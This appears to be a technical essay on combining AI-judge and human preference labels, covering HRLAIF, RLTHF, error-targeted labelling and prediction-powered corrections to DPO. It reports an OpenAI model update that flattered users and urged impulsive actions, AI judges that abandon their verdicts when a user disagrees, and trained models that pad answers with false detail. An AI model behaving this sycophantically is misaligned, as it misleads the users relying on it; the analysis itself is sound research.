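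Self-preference also matters less when the same model writes both answers, as in Constitutional AI, because both are equally familiar to the judge. It matters more when pairs mix answers from several models. In the Tencent study by Li and colleagues, the nine answers to each prompt included some from models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the judge was GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

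### When the judge cannot check the answer

The same study shows what happens when a judge rewards style and misses mistakes. Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to label answers to 18,500 Chinese and English prompts, and trained a 13-billion-parameter model on these labels with reinforcement learning. About 20 people then compared the trained model's answers to 240 new prompts with answers from the model before this training. They also marked each of the trained model's answers as satisfactory only if it was honest, harmless and helpful.

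| Model | Preferred to the starting model | Satisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50% (by definition) | 62.92% |
| Basic AI feedback | 58.13% | 58.33% |
| HRLAIF | 56.87% | 65.00% |

Training on basic AI feedback made people prefer the model's answers more often, but the share of satisfactory answers fell by 4.58 percentage points. Li and colleagues read the answers to find out why. When asked what a $25 haircut costs with a 15% tip, all the models gave the correct $28.75, but the trained ones also showed the calculation and won the comparison. When asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the model trained on basic AI feedback added a long commentary that described the poem inaccurately. The extra detail made correct answers more attractive but also gave the model more chances to say something false.

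People checked 500 of GPT-3.5's labels in each of the main categories. The labels were right on 78% of open questions, but only 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions. The last two results are about as good as guessing, but the labels were not random. Li and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 tended to choose the more detailed and better-styled answer whether or not it was correct. A reward model trained on such labels can learn a clear preference for detail while learning almost nothing about correctness.

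HRLAIF reduced the AI judge's mistakes on mathematics and multiple-choice questions by giving it the correct answers. If both responses in a pair were wrong, they counted as a tie and had no effect on the reward model. Label accuracy rose to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple-choice questions, and the trained model's satisfaction rate finished 2.08 points above where it started.

Li and colleagues added human information in the form of answer keys, not preference labels. Most public datasets already include keys, and people can write them in advance for private data. A preference label covers only one pair of answers, whereas a key can be used to sort any number of answers to the same question, including ones the policy hasn't written yet. This makes keys an efficient form of human feedback wherever a question has one correct answer. They would not have helped with the commentary on the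 poem, because nobody can list in advance everything that such a commentary might get wrong.

The headline numbers are fragile because they come from only 240 prompts, where a fall of 4.58 points is 11 answers and a rise of 2.08 points is five. Satisfaction with mathematics stayed at 25% throughout, even though the labels for mathematics had improved a great deal. Benchmarks are better evidence that something went wrong with basic AI feedback. After 360 steps of training with it, the average score on four benchmarks had dropped from 47.3 to 39.4, while with HRLAIF it held steady. Longer training lowered both averages, which is a typical sign of over-optimization.

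HRLAIF also added 1,000 AI-generated pairs for harmlessness, so the keys were not the only change. A run without these pairs did slightly better on the helpfulness benchmarks, which suggests that the keys were enough to prevent the drop. The accuracy figures are out of date, since current models are far better at mathematics than GPT-3.5, but the same problem will recur wherever a judge labels answers to questions it cannot answer itself.

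Human preference labels can also mislead. The same people preferred the new model in comparisons but marked fewer of its answers as satisfactory. If Li and colleagues had collected only preference labels, even from careful human evaluators, they would have concluded that basic AI feedback had improved the model.

### People reward agreement

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

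A GPT‑4o update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company said that such ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. The update also included other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, and OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish a test that removed one change at a time. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

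Collecting more user ratings would not have removed the bias toward agreement, because two users on opposite sides of an argument may each reward the answer that takes their side. Their combined ratings would then favour agreeing with whoever is asking, without favouring either opinion. The bias comes from users rating answers to their own questions, so paid labellers who judge other people's conversations may have less of it.

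Some of OpenAI's expert testers came closer to finding the fault, though they provided much less feedback. Before the release, they reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the model, so OpenAI released it, which it later called the wrong decision. None of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy, and the testers had not been asked to look for it. Their reports gave early warning of the problem but did not identify it.

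Replacing people with AI judges does not automatically remove the bias towards agreement. Wu asked fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 to choose between two answers, then told them, "I think Response [opposite] is much better", and asked them to reconsider. In the thirteen models for which this part of the experiment ran correctly, the median rate of switching to the other answer was 91%. Labelling software does not normally challenge a judge's choice, so this result overstates the danger in an ordinary pipeline. But it suggests caution about telling a judge which answer the developer or user prefers.

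### Swapped labels and inattention

Wu also tested how closely people keep track of their own choices. Fifty workers on the platform Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After half of the comparisons, they saw the answer they had selected on a new page and had to explain why it was better. On four of these pages, the software instead showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their choice. Psychologists call it "choice blindness" when people fail to notice such a switch, and had previously shown it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions.

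The workers noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Of the 50 workers, 39 missed all four of their swaps. One question asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. A worker chose an answer about the planet Venus, but was then shown the other answer in its place, which described Lucifer itself as a planet. The worker praised this answer as specific and accurate.

In 69 cases, the explanation still matched the answer the worker had originally chosen, even though the page showed the other one. In 42 cases, it described the swapped answer, and in 71 it was too vague to tell, for example "Good response. I like it". Language models did most of this sorting, with manual checks.

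Asking labellers to explain their choices is a common safeguard, but the experiment suggests it would probably not reveal a software fault that records the wrong answer, because many labellers would explain that answer just as readily. The result does not mean that 91% of human labels are wrong, since the swap came after the worker had chosen. The page also showed only one answer, while professional labelling tools often keep both on screen.

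AI feedback can also contain errors. Wu cites UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI ratings, in which a scoring error went unnoticed for months until people inspected the data manually. Correcting the error changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

The experiment's pairs without any trickery are more useful for measuring ordinary labelling noise. On these, the workers' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, not much better than chance. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from close pairs and differences of taste rather than error.

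Accounts of human feedback also often mention that labellers get tired and trust answers written in a confident tone, but the evidence for these faults is thinner. The survey that lists fatigue offers it as an explanation for RLAIF's success, and the worker who praised the claim about Lucifer is a single anecdote. Fatigue could add noise, if tired workers click at random, or a bias much like an AI judge's, if they save effort by always choosing the longer answer.

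### Where AI labels match human ones

Despite these differences, models trained on AI labels often do as well overall as models trained on human labels. The best-known comparison is *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), human evaluators had no significant preference between the two on summaries or helpful dialogue, and rated the model trained on AI labels as more harmless.

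Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, obtained a similar result with a far weaker judge. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on part of HH-RLHF and used it to label the rest. Larger models trained on these labels scored as well as, or better than, models trained on the original human labels for the same pairs. In some cases the small model's labels also worked better than those of GPT-4, which was only prompted.

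Averaging is one likely explanation. The small model was trained on thousands of human labels, so one worker's mistake would have had little influence on it. It could therefore apply the workers' shared preferences more consistently than any of them did, but it would also have passed on their shared biases. The experiment is thus as much a success for human feedback as for AI feedback, which fits the budget comparison by Banerjee and colleagues.

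When the small model contradicted a human label, Tao and Li found that its choice was the better one nearly half the time. This is important for any method that uses people to correct an AI judge. A disagreement shows that at least one of the two is probably wrong, but not which one, and a developer who always sides with the person will replace some correct labels with incorrect ones. (The researchers relied on a reward model and GPT-4 to measure quality, so their results may favour whatever AI judges tend to like.)

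Two models with equal overall scores can also have different faults. One may lose comparisons because it makes factual mistakes, and the other because it is too curt. Comparing the two sources of feedback one type of failure at a time is more useful for deciding how to combine them.

| Failure | What handles it better | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Individual slips by labellers | An AI judge trained on many human labels | Tao and Li: its labels matched or beat the human ones, as scored by other models |
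| Preference for markdown | People | Soumik: people chose it 57% of the time, four of five judges 73% to 97%; only 30 pairs |
| Preference for padding | A different AI judge; people not tested | Soumik: bias ranged from −0.12 to +0.44 |
| Dependence on answer order | An AI judge that sees both orders | Awuni and colleagues: 55% of verdicts changed with the order |
| Preference for the judge's own answers | Probably people, or a judge from another model family | Ansari and colleagues found it in all eight judges; Roytburg and colleagues attribute much of it to difficult questions |
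| Wrong answers to questions with one solution | An AI judge with answer keys from people | Li and colleagues: label accuracy rose from 48% to 82% on multiple-choice questions |
| Agreement with the user | Expert testers, ahead of user ratings | OpenAI: testers sensed a problem that user ratings had probably made worse; one case |
| Refusals rewarded by the labelling instructions | An AI judge with revised principles | Constitutional AI, though its first training stage may explain part of the improvement |
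| Wrongly recorded labels | People who inspect the stored data | Wu: workers missed 91% of swaps, and manual inspection exposed the UltraFeedback error |

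## Choosing which examples people should label

Suppose an AI judge has labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and 5,000 of them compare a padded answer with a shorter, better one. The judge picks the padded answer in 80% of these 5,000 pairs, so 4,000 labels are wrong and 1,000 are right, and a reward model trained on them learns to favour padding. To reverse this, developers have to add more than 3,000 correct human labels on pairs of this kind, so that the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones.

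Only one pair in twenty shows the failure, so people labeling pairs at random need about 60,000 labels to get 3,000 useful ones. At $1.30 per label, that costs $78,000, compared with $3,900 if they label only pairs that show the failure. Developers can cut the 3,000 labels to 750, and the cost to $975, by including four copies of each human label in the training data. They can also delete the AI label whenever a person relabels a pair. Four out of five replacements then remove a wrong label as well as adding a right one, so about 1,900 labels are enough without copying.

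This arithmetic assumes that the reward model treats the 5,000 pairs as identical, but real pairs differ in topic and wording. If most of the 750 human labels are for pairs about cooking, the reward model may learn to penalize padding in recipes and still reward it everywhere else. Copying a label also copies any mistake in it. In practice, nobody has marked which 5,000 pairs show the failure, and finding them is the hardest step.

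### How RLTHF finds doubtful labels

RLTHF (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback) searches for mislabelled pairs by checking how well each AI label fits with the others. Xu and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. As in ordinary RLAIF, a general-purpose model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) first labels every pair using a short task description and a list of criteria. The researchers then train an initial reward model on these labels.

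They then use the reward model to score the same pairs it was trained on. For each pair, they subtract the score of the answer the AI judge rejected from the score of the answer it chose, and rank the pairs by this gap. A large positive gap means the label fits patterns found throughout the dataset. A gap near zero means the reward model scores the two answers about equally. A negative gap means it scores the rejected answer higher, even though it was trained on the judge's label.

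A reward model's predictions can contradict some of its training labels because it is trained to fit all of them at once. If the AI judge mislabels one pair of recipes but labels a hundred similar pairs correctly, the correct labels outweigh the wrong one. This only works where the judge is right about most similar pairs.

The gaps form a falling curve with two bends when plotted from largest to smallest. The researchers use the curve's slope to locate the bends, and call the upper one the elbow and the lower one the knee.

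- Above the elbow, gaps are large and most AI labels are right.
- Between the elbow and the knee, the researchers expect the labels to be right only slightly more than half the time.
- Below the knee, the labels are least reliable.
- Further down is the reflection point, where the gap is as far below zero as the elbow's is above it. If the elbow is at +2, the reflection point is at −2.

Below the reflection point, the reward model's scores contradict the labels as strongly as they support the trusted labels above the elbow, so the method flips those labels without human review. People start labelling at the reflection point, where pairs are likely to be mislabelled but the reward model is less certain.

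The next reward model trains on the human labels and the AI labels that look safe. The back-off ratio sets how far above the knee the safe region starts. A higher ratio gives cleaner but less varied data. The researchers lowered it from 60% to 10% over successive rounds. The amplification ratio is the number of times each human label appears in the training data, normally four. In the counting example, amplification adds correct votes and back-off removes wrong ones. If back-off removed all 5,000 AI labels on the padded answers, even a handful of correct human labels would be enough to win the vote.

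The new reward model scores every pair again, which moves different pairs into the doubtful region, and people label another batch. Xu and colleagues ran these rounds on a random quarter of each dataset, with people labelling 4% of that quarter in each round. They then used the last reward model to relabel the whole dataset. Labelling in rounds beat labelling everything at once by up to 4.2%, but batches of 8% worked about as well as batches of 4%.

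### What the targeted labels achieved

Targeted human labels on 6% of HH-RLHF raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and their summaries, human labels on 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Labeling the same number of randomly chosen pairs in HH-RLHF raised accuracy by only about one point. This is roughly the expected gain, because GPT-4o had mislabeled around a quarter of the pairs, and correcting a random 6% of the labels fixes only about 6% of those mistakes.

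Targeting explains only part of the reduction to 6%. All the human labels went to one quarter of the dataset, where they covered 24% of the pairs, about as many as GPT-4o had probably mislabelled. Targeting therefore avoided about three quarters of the human labels that quarter would have needed, and the rest of the reduction came from using less data. The paper does not compare RLTHF with a reward model trained on human labels for the whole quarter.

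The researchers also used DPO to train a policy with 3 billion parameters on each set of labels. The table shows how often each policy's answers beat those of the same model before preference training.

| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, after the researchers' corrections | 55.7% | 60.2% |
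| All human, as originally recorded | 51.0% | 59.4% |

On both datasets, the combination beat either source alone, unlike the untargeted mixtures in the Banerjee experiments. The lead over all-human labels was small, at 2.4 points on HH-RLHF and 2.1 on TL;DR. Chance alone probably does not explain it, since each win rate has a sampling error of about 0.8 points with 4,000 test prompts. However, an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the answers, and no people compared them. The researchers avoided GPT models as judges because GPT-4o had supplied the labels, and they asked Claude for the ranking that most humans would give.

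Finding the right pairs was not enough by itself. When Xu and colleagues turned off both back-off and amplification, five rounds of targeted labels raised accuracy from 75.0% to 75.8% on HH-RLHF and from 74.7% to 76.0% on TL;DR. The full method reached 87.7% and 83.7%. These tests started from labels by GPT-4o mini, a weaker judge. By the fifth round, a fifth of the pairs in the working quarter had human labels, but the remaining AI errors still outweighed them. Back-off may matter more than amplification. With back-off but without amplification, accuracy rose more slowly at first but improved more in later rounds.

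This weakens the comparison with random choice. The random baseline, as described, simply mixes human labels into the AI ones, without back-off or copying, and targeted labels also brought almost no benefit when mixed in this way. The paper does not include a run that chooses pairs at random but keeps back-off and copying, which would be needed to measure how much the choice of pairs contributes.

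### Where the "human" labels came from

An accuracy near 90% is unusually high for HH-RLHF, where Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of pairs. The AI judge in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) matched 68% of the human choices on 155,577 pairs from Arena, a public site where users vote on model answers.

According to an appendix to the paper, RLTHF edited the human labels already stored in its datasets and used them in place of new human judgements. It trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped every label that the reward model contradicted, which reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. All the experiments treated the edited labels as the truth, so the stand-in for human judgement came partly from a reward model.

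Flipping suspect labels is an established way to clean preference data. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of cleaning methods, includes a more careful version that averages the gaps from eight reward models. The flipping also seems to have helped, since the policy trained on the edited labels won 55.7% of comparisons on HH-RLHF, against 51.0% with the originals. But the edited training labels all agree with one reward model, which makes them easier for another reward model to learn than real human choices. If the researchers flipped test labels at the same rate and the remaining errors fell evenly, 89.6% accuracy on the edited labels would mean about 70% agreement with what people actually chose, which would be an ordinary result.

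The editing also removes a problem that a live project would face. Xu and colleagues point out that the hard pairs RLTHF sends to people are mixed with human mistakes, which would spread into later rounds if the original labels were used. They regard this as an unfair penalty, because people who have fewer pairs to label should make fewer mistakes. That is plausible for slips made in a hurry but less so for close calls, and a batch of only hard pairs may be more tiring than an ordinary one. A real RLTHF project would also collect many labels on pairs where the person contradicts the AI judge, and Tao and Li's results suggest that the person is often wrong in these cases.

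### Choosing by doubt, disagreement or predicted error

A simpler rule than RLTHF's is to have a language model label everything and send people the items it is least confident about. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a study of labelling historical documents, describes this as the dominant approach. *HyPAC* (2026) adds a statistical guarantee on the error rate. *Double Triangle Annotation* also reports that people who see the model's label tend to defer to it, so developers should hide the AI judge's choice from anyone correcting it.

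Disagreement between several judges can also indicate doubt. The idea of choosing examples that split a committee of models dates from 1992, according to the review of earlier work in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026). *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, gives a sense of how useful a split vote is. Four people judged 50 pairs on which three AI votes had been unanimous and 50 on which they had split two to one. Where the people reached a consensus, it matched the AI label on 77.4% of the unanimous pairs and 57.9% of the split ones.

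In this very small sample, about 23% of unanimous votes were wrong, compared with 42% of split votes. Sending split pairs to people is a better use of money than sending unanimous ones. But if four out of five pairs in a full dataset were unanimous, every 100 pairs would contain about 18 errors among the unanimous pairs and 8 among the split ones. A developer who checked every split pair would still miss more than two thirds of the errors.

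Statistical theory also favours labelling uncertain pairs, for a different reason. Liu and colleagues explain that a label contributes little to a reward model when its outcome is nearly certain in advance. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the information in a label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first answer wins. This is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.05 at 95%. But this reasoning depends on p being correct. If the AI judge gives one answer a 95% chance of winning but most people would prefer the other, a human label is very valuable, yet a rule that selects uncertain pairs would not select that pair for labelling.

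Other methods try to predict the AI judge's mistakes. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which covers using language models to classify texts for research, includes as one option a decision-tree model that learns from the AI's labels and stated confidence which labels are likely to be wrong. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Miranda and colleagues applied the same general idea to preference training by learning to route each comparison to people or to a language model.

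Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, follow Miranda and colleagues in training on human labels for the selected pairs and AI labels for the rest, but they use other models to predict the errors. A small model, Qwen3-4B, acts as the AI judge and gives the first answer a probability p of being preferred. Three larger models make the same prediction, and m is their average. If m were the true probability, the expected squared error of the judge's label would be

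expected error = m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p²

If the judge gives p = 50% for a pair, the expected error is 0.25 whatever the three larger models predict. If the judge gives 90% and the larger models average 20%, the expected error is 0.65, so this pair goes to people first, even though the judge is confident about it. A rule based on the judge's own uncertainty would pick the 50% pair instead. A rule based on disagreement among the larger models would also skip the second pair if all three gave 20%. If the judge and the larger models all give 90%, the expected error is only 0.09, and the pair stays with the AI judge even if all the models are wrong.

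The next table shows how much of the total label error each method removed on one of the collections when it could request true labels for 20% of the pairs. The percentages come from the scores that Ding and colleagues report.

| Method | Pairs it selects | Share of label error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Active preference learning | those with the clearest predicted winner | 5% |
| Random choice | any | 20% |
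| Judge's uncertainty | those on which the judge is least sure | 27% |
| BAL-PM | those on which the larger models disagree, with varied prompts | 28% |
| Disagreement | those on which the larger models disagree | 30% |
| Predicted error | those on which the larger models contradict the judge | 47% |
| Perfect knowledge | those with the largest actual errors | 82% |

Active preference learning did worse than random choice because it picks pairs with a clear predicted winner, and those pairs usually have correct labels already. It was designed to find the pairs that teach the policy the most, not to repair labels. Choosing pairs by uncertainty or disagreement beat random choice, but by much less than choosing them by predicted error did.

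Ding and colleagues then trained policies with DPO. Labels chosen by predicted error, with extra weight for some users, produced 75% to 86% of the improvement from a full set of true labels, compared with 50% to 59% for the BAL-PM labels. In absolute terms, the difference was only 0.3 to 0.5 points of predictive accuracy, and the whole improvement was probably a point or two.

These experiments also used no labels from live people, because the "users" were written profiles with synthetic preferences. In the final evaluation, 13 human raters ranked the trained models' answers by how well they suited 96 combinations of profile and prompt. Models trained with predicted-error labels had an average rank of 2.30, close to the 2.31 for models trained on all the true labels and better than the 2.75 for random choice. The fully labelled models came first more often than the predicted-error models,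 in 38% of rankings compared with 27%.

Ding and colleagues mainly studied whose preferences a limited budget should cover. An AI judge may predict some users' preferences much less accurately than others', and choosing labels for the greatest average gain can leave those users poorly represented. When the researchers doubled the weight of a chosen tenth of the users, that group received over a third of the human labels. Its labels improved by 9 to 10 points, while the average for all users fell slightly. Adding a second weight for poorly predicted users recovered part of the loss. In ordinary preference training, people make this choice only implicitly, through whatever rule they use to select pairs.

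Gains from selection have been hard to reproduce in some other settings. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used perfectly consistent synthetic labels on simulated control tasks. With real labels from crowdworkers, no method for choosing comparisons did better than a version of itself that chose at random. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found that active preference learning gave no consistent gain over random choice for language models. Positive results usually rely on substitutes for human labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, selects which answers to compare and then has a large language model label them.

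### Errors that the judge makes with confidence

AI judges tend to be overconfident, stating higher confidence than their accuracy justifies. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes this as a widespread fault even in the best models of its time, and it persists in newer ones. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-6 stated a confidence of at least 90% for between 25% and 41% of its errors on preference pairs. If developers accepted every label at or above that threshold, people would never see those errors. For JEV, a cheaper judge that outputs a probability for each verdict, the share was 12% to 21%. On prose with no reference answer, every language model in the study judged little better than chance but was still confident.

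Adding more AI judges is of limited help in finding errors, because the judges often make the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) checked 83 high-confidence errors by JEV against the combined verdict of three stronger language models. The panel gave the same wrong answer in 82 cases. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 models judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. On three test sets, all 32 contradicted the human label on 38, 8 and 4 items. Independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. Some of these items may be difficult or have a questionable human label, but a method that selects examples on which judges disagree would miss them all.

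Choosing judges from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, which suggests mixing developers. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The 2025 study also found that more accurate models share more errors. As judges improve, they make fewer mistakes, but comparing them with other judges becomes less likely to reveal the mistakes that remain.

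RLTHF has the same weakness, because it builds its ranking from the AI judge's own labels. In the counting example, the judge prefers padding in 80% of the affected pairs, so the reward model learns a gap of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, in favour of the padded answer. The 4,000 wrong labels then have a gap of +1.4 and look well supported, while the 1,000 correct labels have a gap of −1.4 and look like mistakes.

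The outcome depends on where the reflection point falls. If the correct labels are above it, people may review and confirm them, and copying each one four times gives 4,000 right votes against 4,000 wrong ones. The judge's exceptions have then helped reveal the failure. If the correct labels are below the reflection point, the method flips them automatically, which makes all 5,000 labels wrong. If the judge had preferred padding every time, there would have been no exceptions to find with the ranking.

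As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample of the trusted labels before the first round, and the developers revise the judge's prompt if agreement is low. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 pairs in the example. If half of the 100,000 pairs are in the trusted region, the padding errors make up 8% of that region, so people would find at most about eight of them in the sample. People disagree about ordinary pairs too often for eight errors to count as low agreement.

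A better safeguard is to spend part of the human budget on pairs chosen at random, regardless of the judge's confidence. Five hundred random labels cost $650. About 25 would fall on pairs with the padding problem, and the AI judge would have got 20 of those wrong. If the judge and the labellers agree as often as they did on the Arena data, they would disagree on about 160 pairs, so one in eight disagreements would involve padding. Someone reading them might well notice the pattern, and could then search all 100,000 pairs for large differences in length. Too few of the random labels fall on padded pairs to outweigh the judge's errors, but they can help identify which pairs people should label next. The same sample can also be used to estimate the judge's bias, which is needed for statistical corrections to the training loss.

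## Correcting the training loss with a small human sample

Developers can correct for an AI judge's bias without finding out which of its labels are wrong. People and the judge both label the same small random sample, and the developers measure how much higher or lower a result is with the judge's labels than with the human labels. They then compute the result from the judge's labels on the large dataset and subtract this difference. The result can be a metric, such as a win rate, or the loss used to train the policy.

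### Correcting a win rate

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a great many model predictions, and they trace the formula for averages back to survey sampling. For a win rate, let Y be 1 if a person prefers the new model's answer and 0 otherwise, and let f be the judge's label for the same pair:

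corrected win rate = (average of f over the large AI-labelled set) − (average of f − Y over the human-labelled sample)

If both sets are random draws from the same pool of pairs, the expected value of this estimate is

E[f] − (E[f] − E[Y]) = E[Y]

The judge's bias cancels whatever its size or cause, which leaves only sampling error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the exact variance for yes/no labels. With N AI labels, n human labels, a judge that reports a win rate of p, a disagreement rate D and a bias b, it is

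variance = p(1 − p)/N + (D − b²)/n

Suppose the true win rate is 50%, and developers have 2,000 human labels and 100,000 AI labels. The human labels alone give a standard error of √(0.25/2,000) = 0.0112, or about 1.1 percentage points. If the AI judge disagrees with people on 20% of pairs and overstates the win rate by 6 points, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.0100, equivalent to using about 2,480 human labels alone. If the judge disagrees on only 5% of pairs and has a 2-point bias, the standard error falls to 0.0052, equivalent to about 9,200 human labels.

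Without the correction, the first judge seems far better than it is. Its 100,000 labels have a standard error of only 0.0016, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 55.7% to 56.3%, well above the true value of 50%.

The second term of the variance depends on how often the judge and people disagree, so a poor judge can make the corrected estimate worse than human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by adding a weight λ:

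corrected win rate = (average of Y over the human sample) + λ × (average of f over the large set − average of f over the human sample)

At λ = 1 this is the original formula, and at λ = 0 it leaves out the judge. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, so developers can choose the value that minimizes variance. The next table applies this to the two judges above and to a third that disagrees with people on 32% of pairs, like the judge tested on the Arena data.

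| Disagreement rate | Bias | Value at λ = 1, in human labels | Best λ | Value at the best λ, in human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | 9,200 | 0.88 | 9,800 |
| 20% | 6 points | 2,480 | 0.60 | 3,120 |
| 32% | 6 points | 1,560 | 0.36 | 2,300 |

At λ = 1, the third judge reduces the value of 2,000 human labels to that of 1,560. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that tuning λ reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. R² is 0.81 for the first judge, 0.37 for the second and 0.13 for the third. An agreement rate of 80% saves little more than a third of the human labels, because a coin toss would agree with people half the time.

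The untuned correction with the 20% judge saves money only if the AI labels already exist, as they usually do in preference training. At the prices used earlier, 100,000 AI labels cost $1,000, while 480 extra human labels cost $624.

### From a win rate to a loss

A training loss is also an average over pairs, so the same subtraction works. *PPI++* writes it, at λ = 1, as

corrected loss = (loss on AI labels, large set) + (loss on human labels, small sample) − (loss on AI labels, small sample)

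In the earlier example, 5,000 of the 100,000 pairs compare a padded answer with a better, shorter one, and the judge labels 4,000 of these wrongly. People now label 2,000 pairs chosen at random. About 100 of them are padding pairs like these, and the judge has mislabeled about 80. Because the loss averages each set separately, each pair in the sample counts 50 times as much as a pair in the large set. With that weighting, subtracting the judge's labels on the sample cancels about 4,000 wrong labels and 1,000 right ones, and the human labels add about 5,000 right ones. This removes the preference for padding for $2,600, and nobody has to know beforehand that padding is the problem. The correction would also work if the judge preferred padding every time, in which case there would be no exceptions for people to find using RLTHF's ranking.

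A weight of 50 also magnifies labeling mistakes and the effect of chance in sampling. One careless human label counts 50 times. If a failure affects only 100 of the 100,000 pairs, the sample would include about two of them on average, and none about one time in seven. Random sampling therefore suits common failures, but finding rare ones still requires a targeted search.

The two approaches can be combined if developers record how they chose the pairs. If they sample suspicious pairs at ten times the normal rate, each of those pairs should count a tenth as much in the correction. Otherwise, they would correct all the pairs using the judge's error rate on hard ones. Every pair also needs some chance of selection, because a sample without "easy" pairs contains no information about the judge's errors on them.

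With DPO the correction takes a very simple form. Wherever the person and the judge agree, the two losses on the small sample cancel. Where they disagree, the difference is

−log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d) = −d

where d is the policy's score gap in favour of the answer the person chose. The human sample thus affects training only through the disagreements, and each one pushes the policy towards the human choice with constant force. In ordinary DPO, the push fades once the policy ranks a pair correctly. Here it never fades, so a large model that memorizes a few hundred disagreements can lower the loss without limit while learning nothing general from them. Short training runs or a cap on d would contain the problem.

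The judge must also be independent of the sample. If developers have trained it on the same 2,000 human labels, it will agree with them unusually well, and the correction will be too small. To avoid this, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) proposes that developers split the human labels into parts, train a predictor on all but one, measure its errors on the part left out, and repeat until they have left out each part once.

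A correction can also go out of date. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction calibrated on one model's answers may not work as well on another's. In reinforcement learning, the policy's answers change throughout training, so a human sample collected early in training may be a poor guide to the judge's bias on later answers.

### Debiased DPO

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, built this correction into DPO. Writing ℓ for the DPO loss on one pair, their loss is

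Loss = (average of ℓ with the AI label, large set) − (average of w × [ℓ with the AI label − ℓ with the human label], human sample)

The weight w is new. It adjusts for human labels that come from an older project, in which a different generator wrote the answers. The judge's errors on those answers may differ from its errors on the new ones. To compute w, Xia and colleagues divide the probability that the new generator would write each answer by the probability that the old one would, then multiply the two ratios for the pair. Statisticians call this density-ratio reweighting.

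Suppose 20% of the old model's answers are padded and 40% of the new model's are. A padded answer gets a ratio of 0.4/0.2 = 2 and a concise one 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Multiplying the ratios of the two answers in a pair gives a weight of 4 for two padded answers, 1.5 for a mixed pair, and 0.56 for two concise answers. After weighting, the old sample has the same mix of pairs as the new dataset.

Real weights vary much more, because the method compares the probabilities of exact texts. If the new model gives every token of a 200-token answer a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the ratio is 1.05 to the power of 200, or about 17,000. A handful of pairs can therefore dominate the correction. The weights also adjust only for which model generated the answers. If the old project used different prompts, the bias from that difference remains.

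Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy's reward can fall short of the best achievable. Leaving out constant factors, it is

shortfall ≤ 1/(βq) × [ √(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in w) ]

Here v measures how flexible the policy is, ν is the disagreement rate, and q is a lower limit on the reference model's probabilities and on the weights. The three terms in the bracket have different remedies:

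- √(v/N) comes from the finite number of AI labels. Four times as many halve it.
- √(vν/n) comes from estimating the judge's bias on a small human sample. It shrinks with more human labels or a better judge.
- √ν × (error in w) comes from misjudging the difference between the two generators. It vanishes if both samples come from the same model, or if the developers know both models' probabilities exactly.

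The factor outside the bracket grows as β shrinks, because small errors in the loss can change the policy a lot when it is only weakly constrained to stay close to the reference model.

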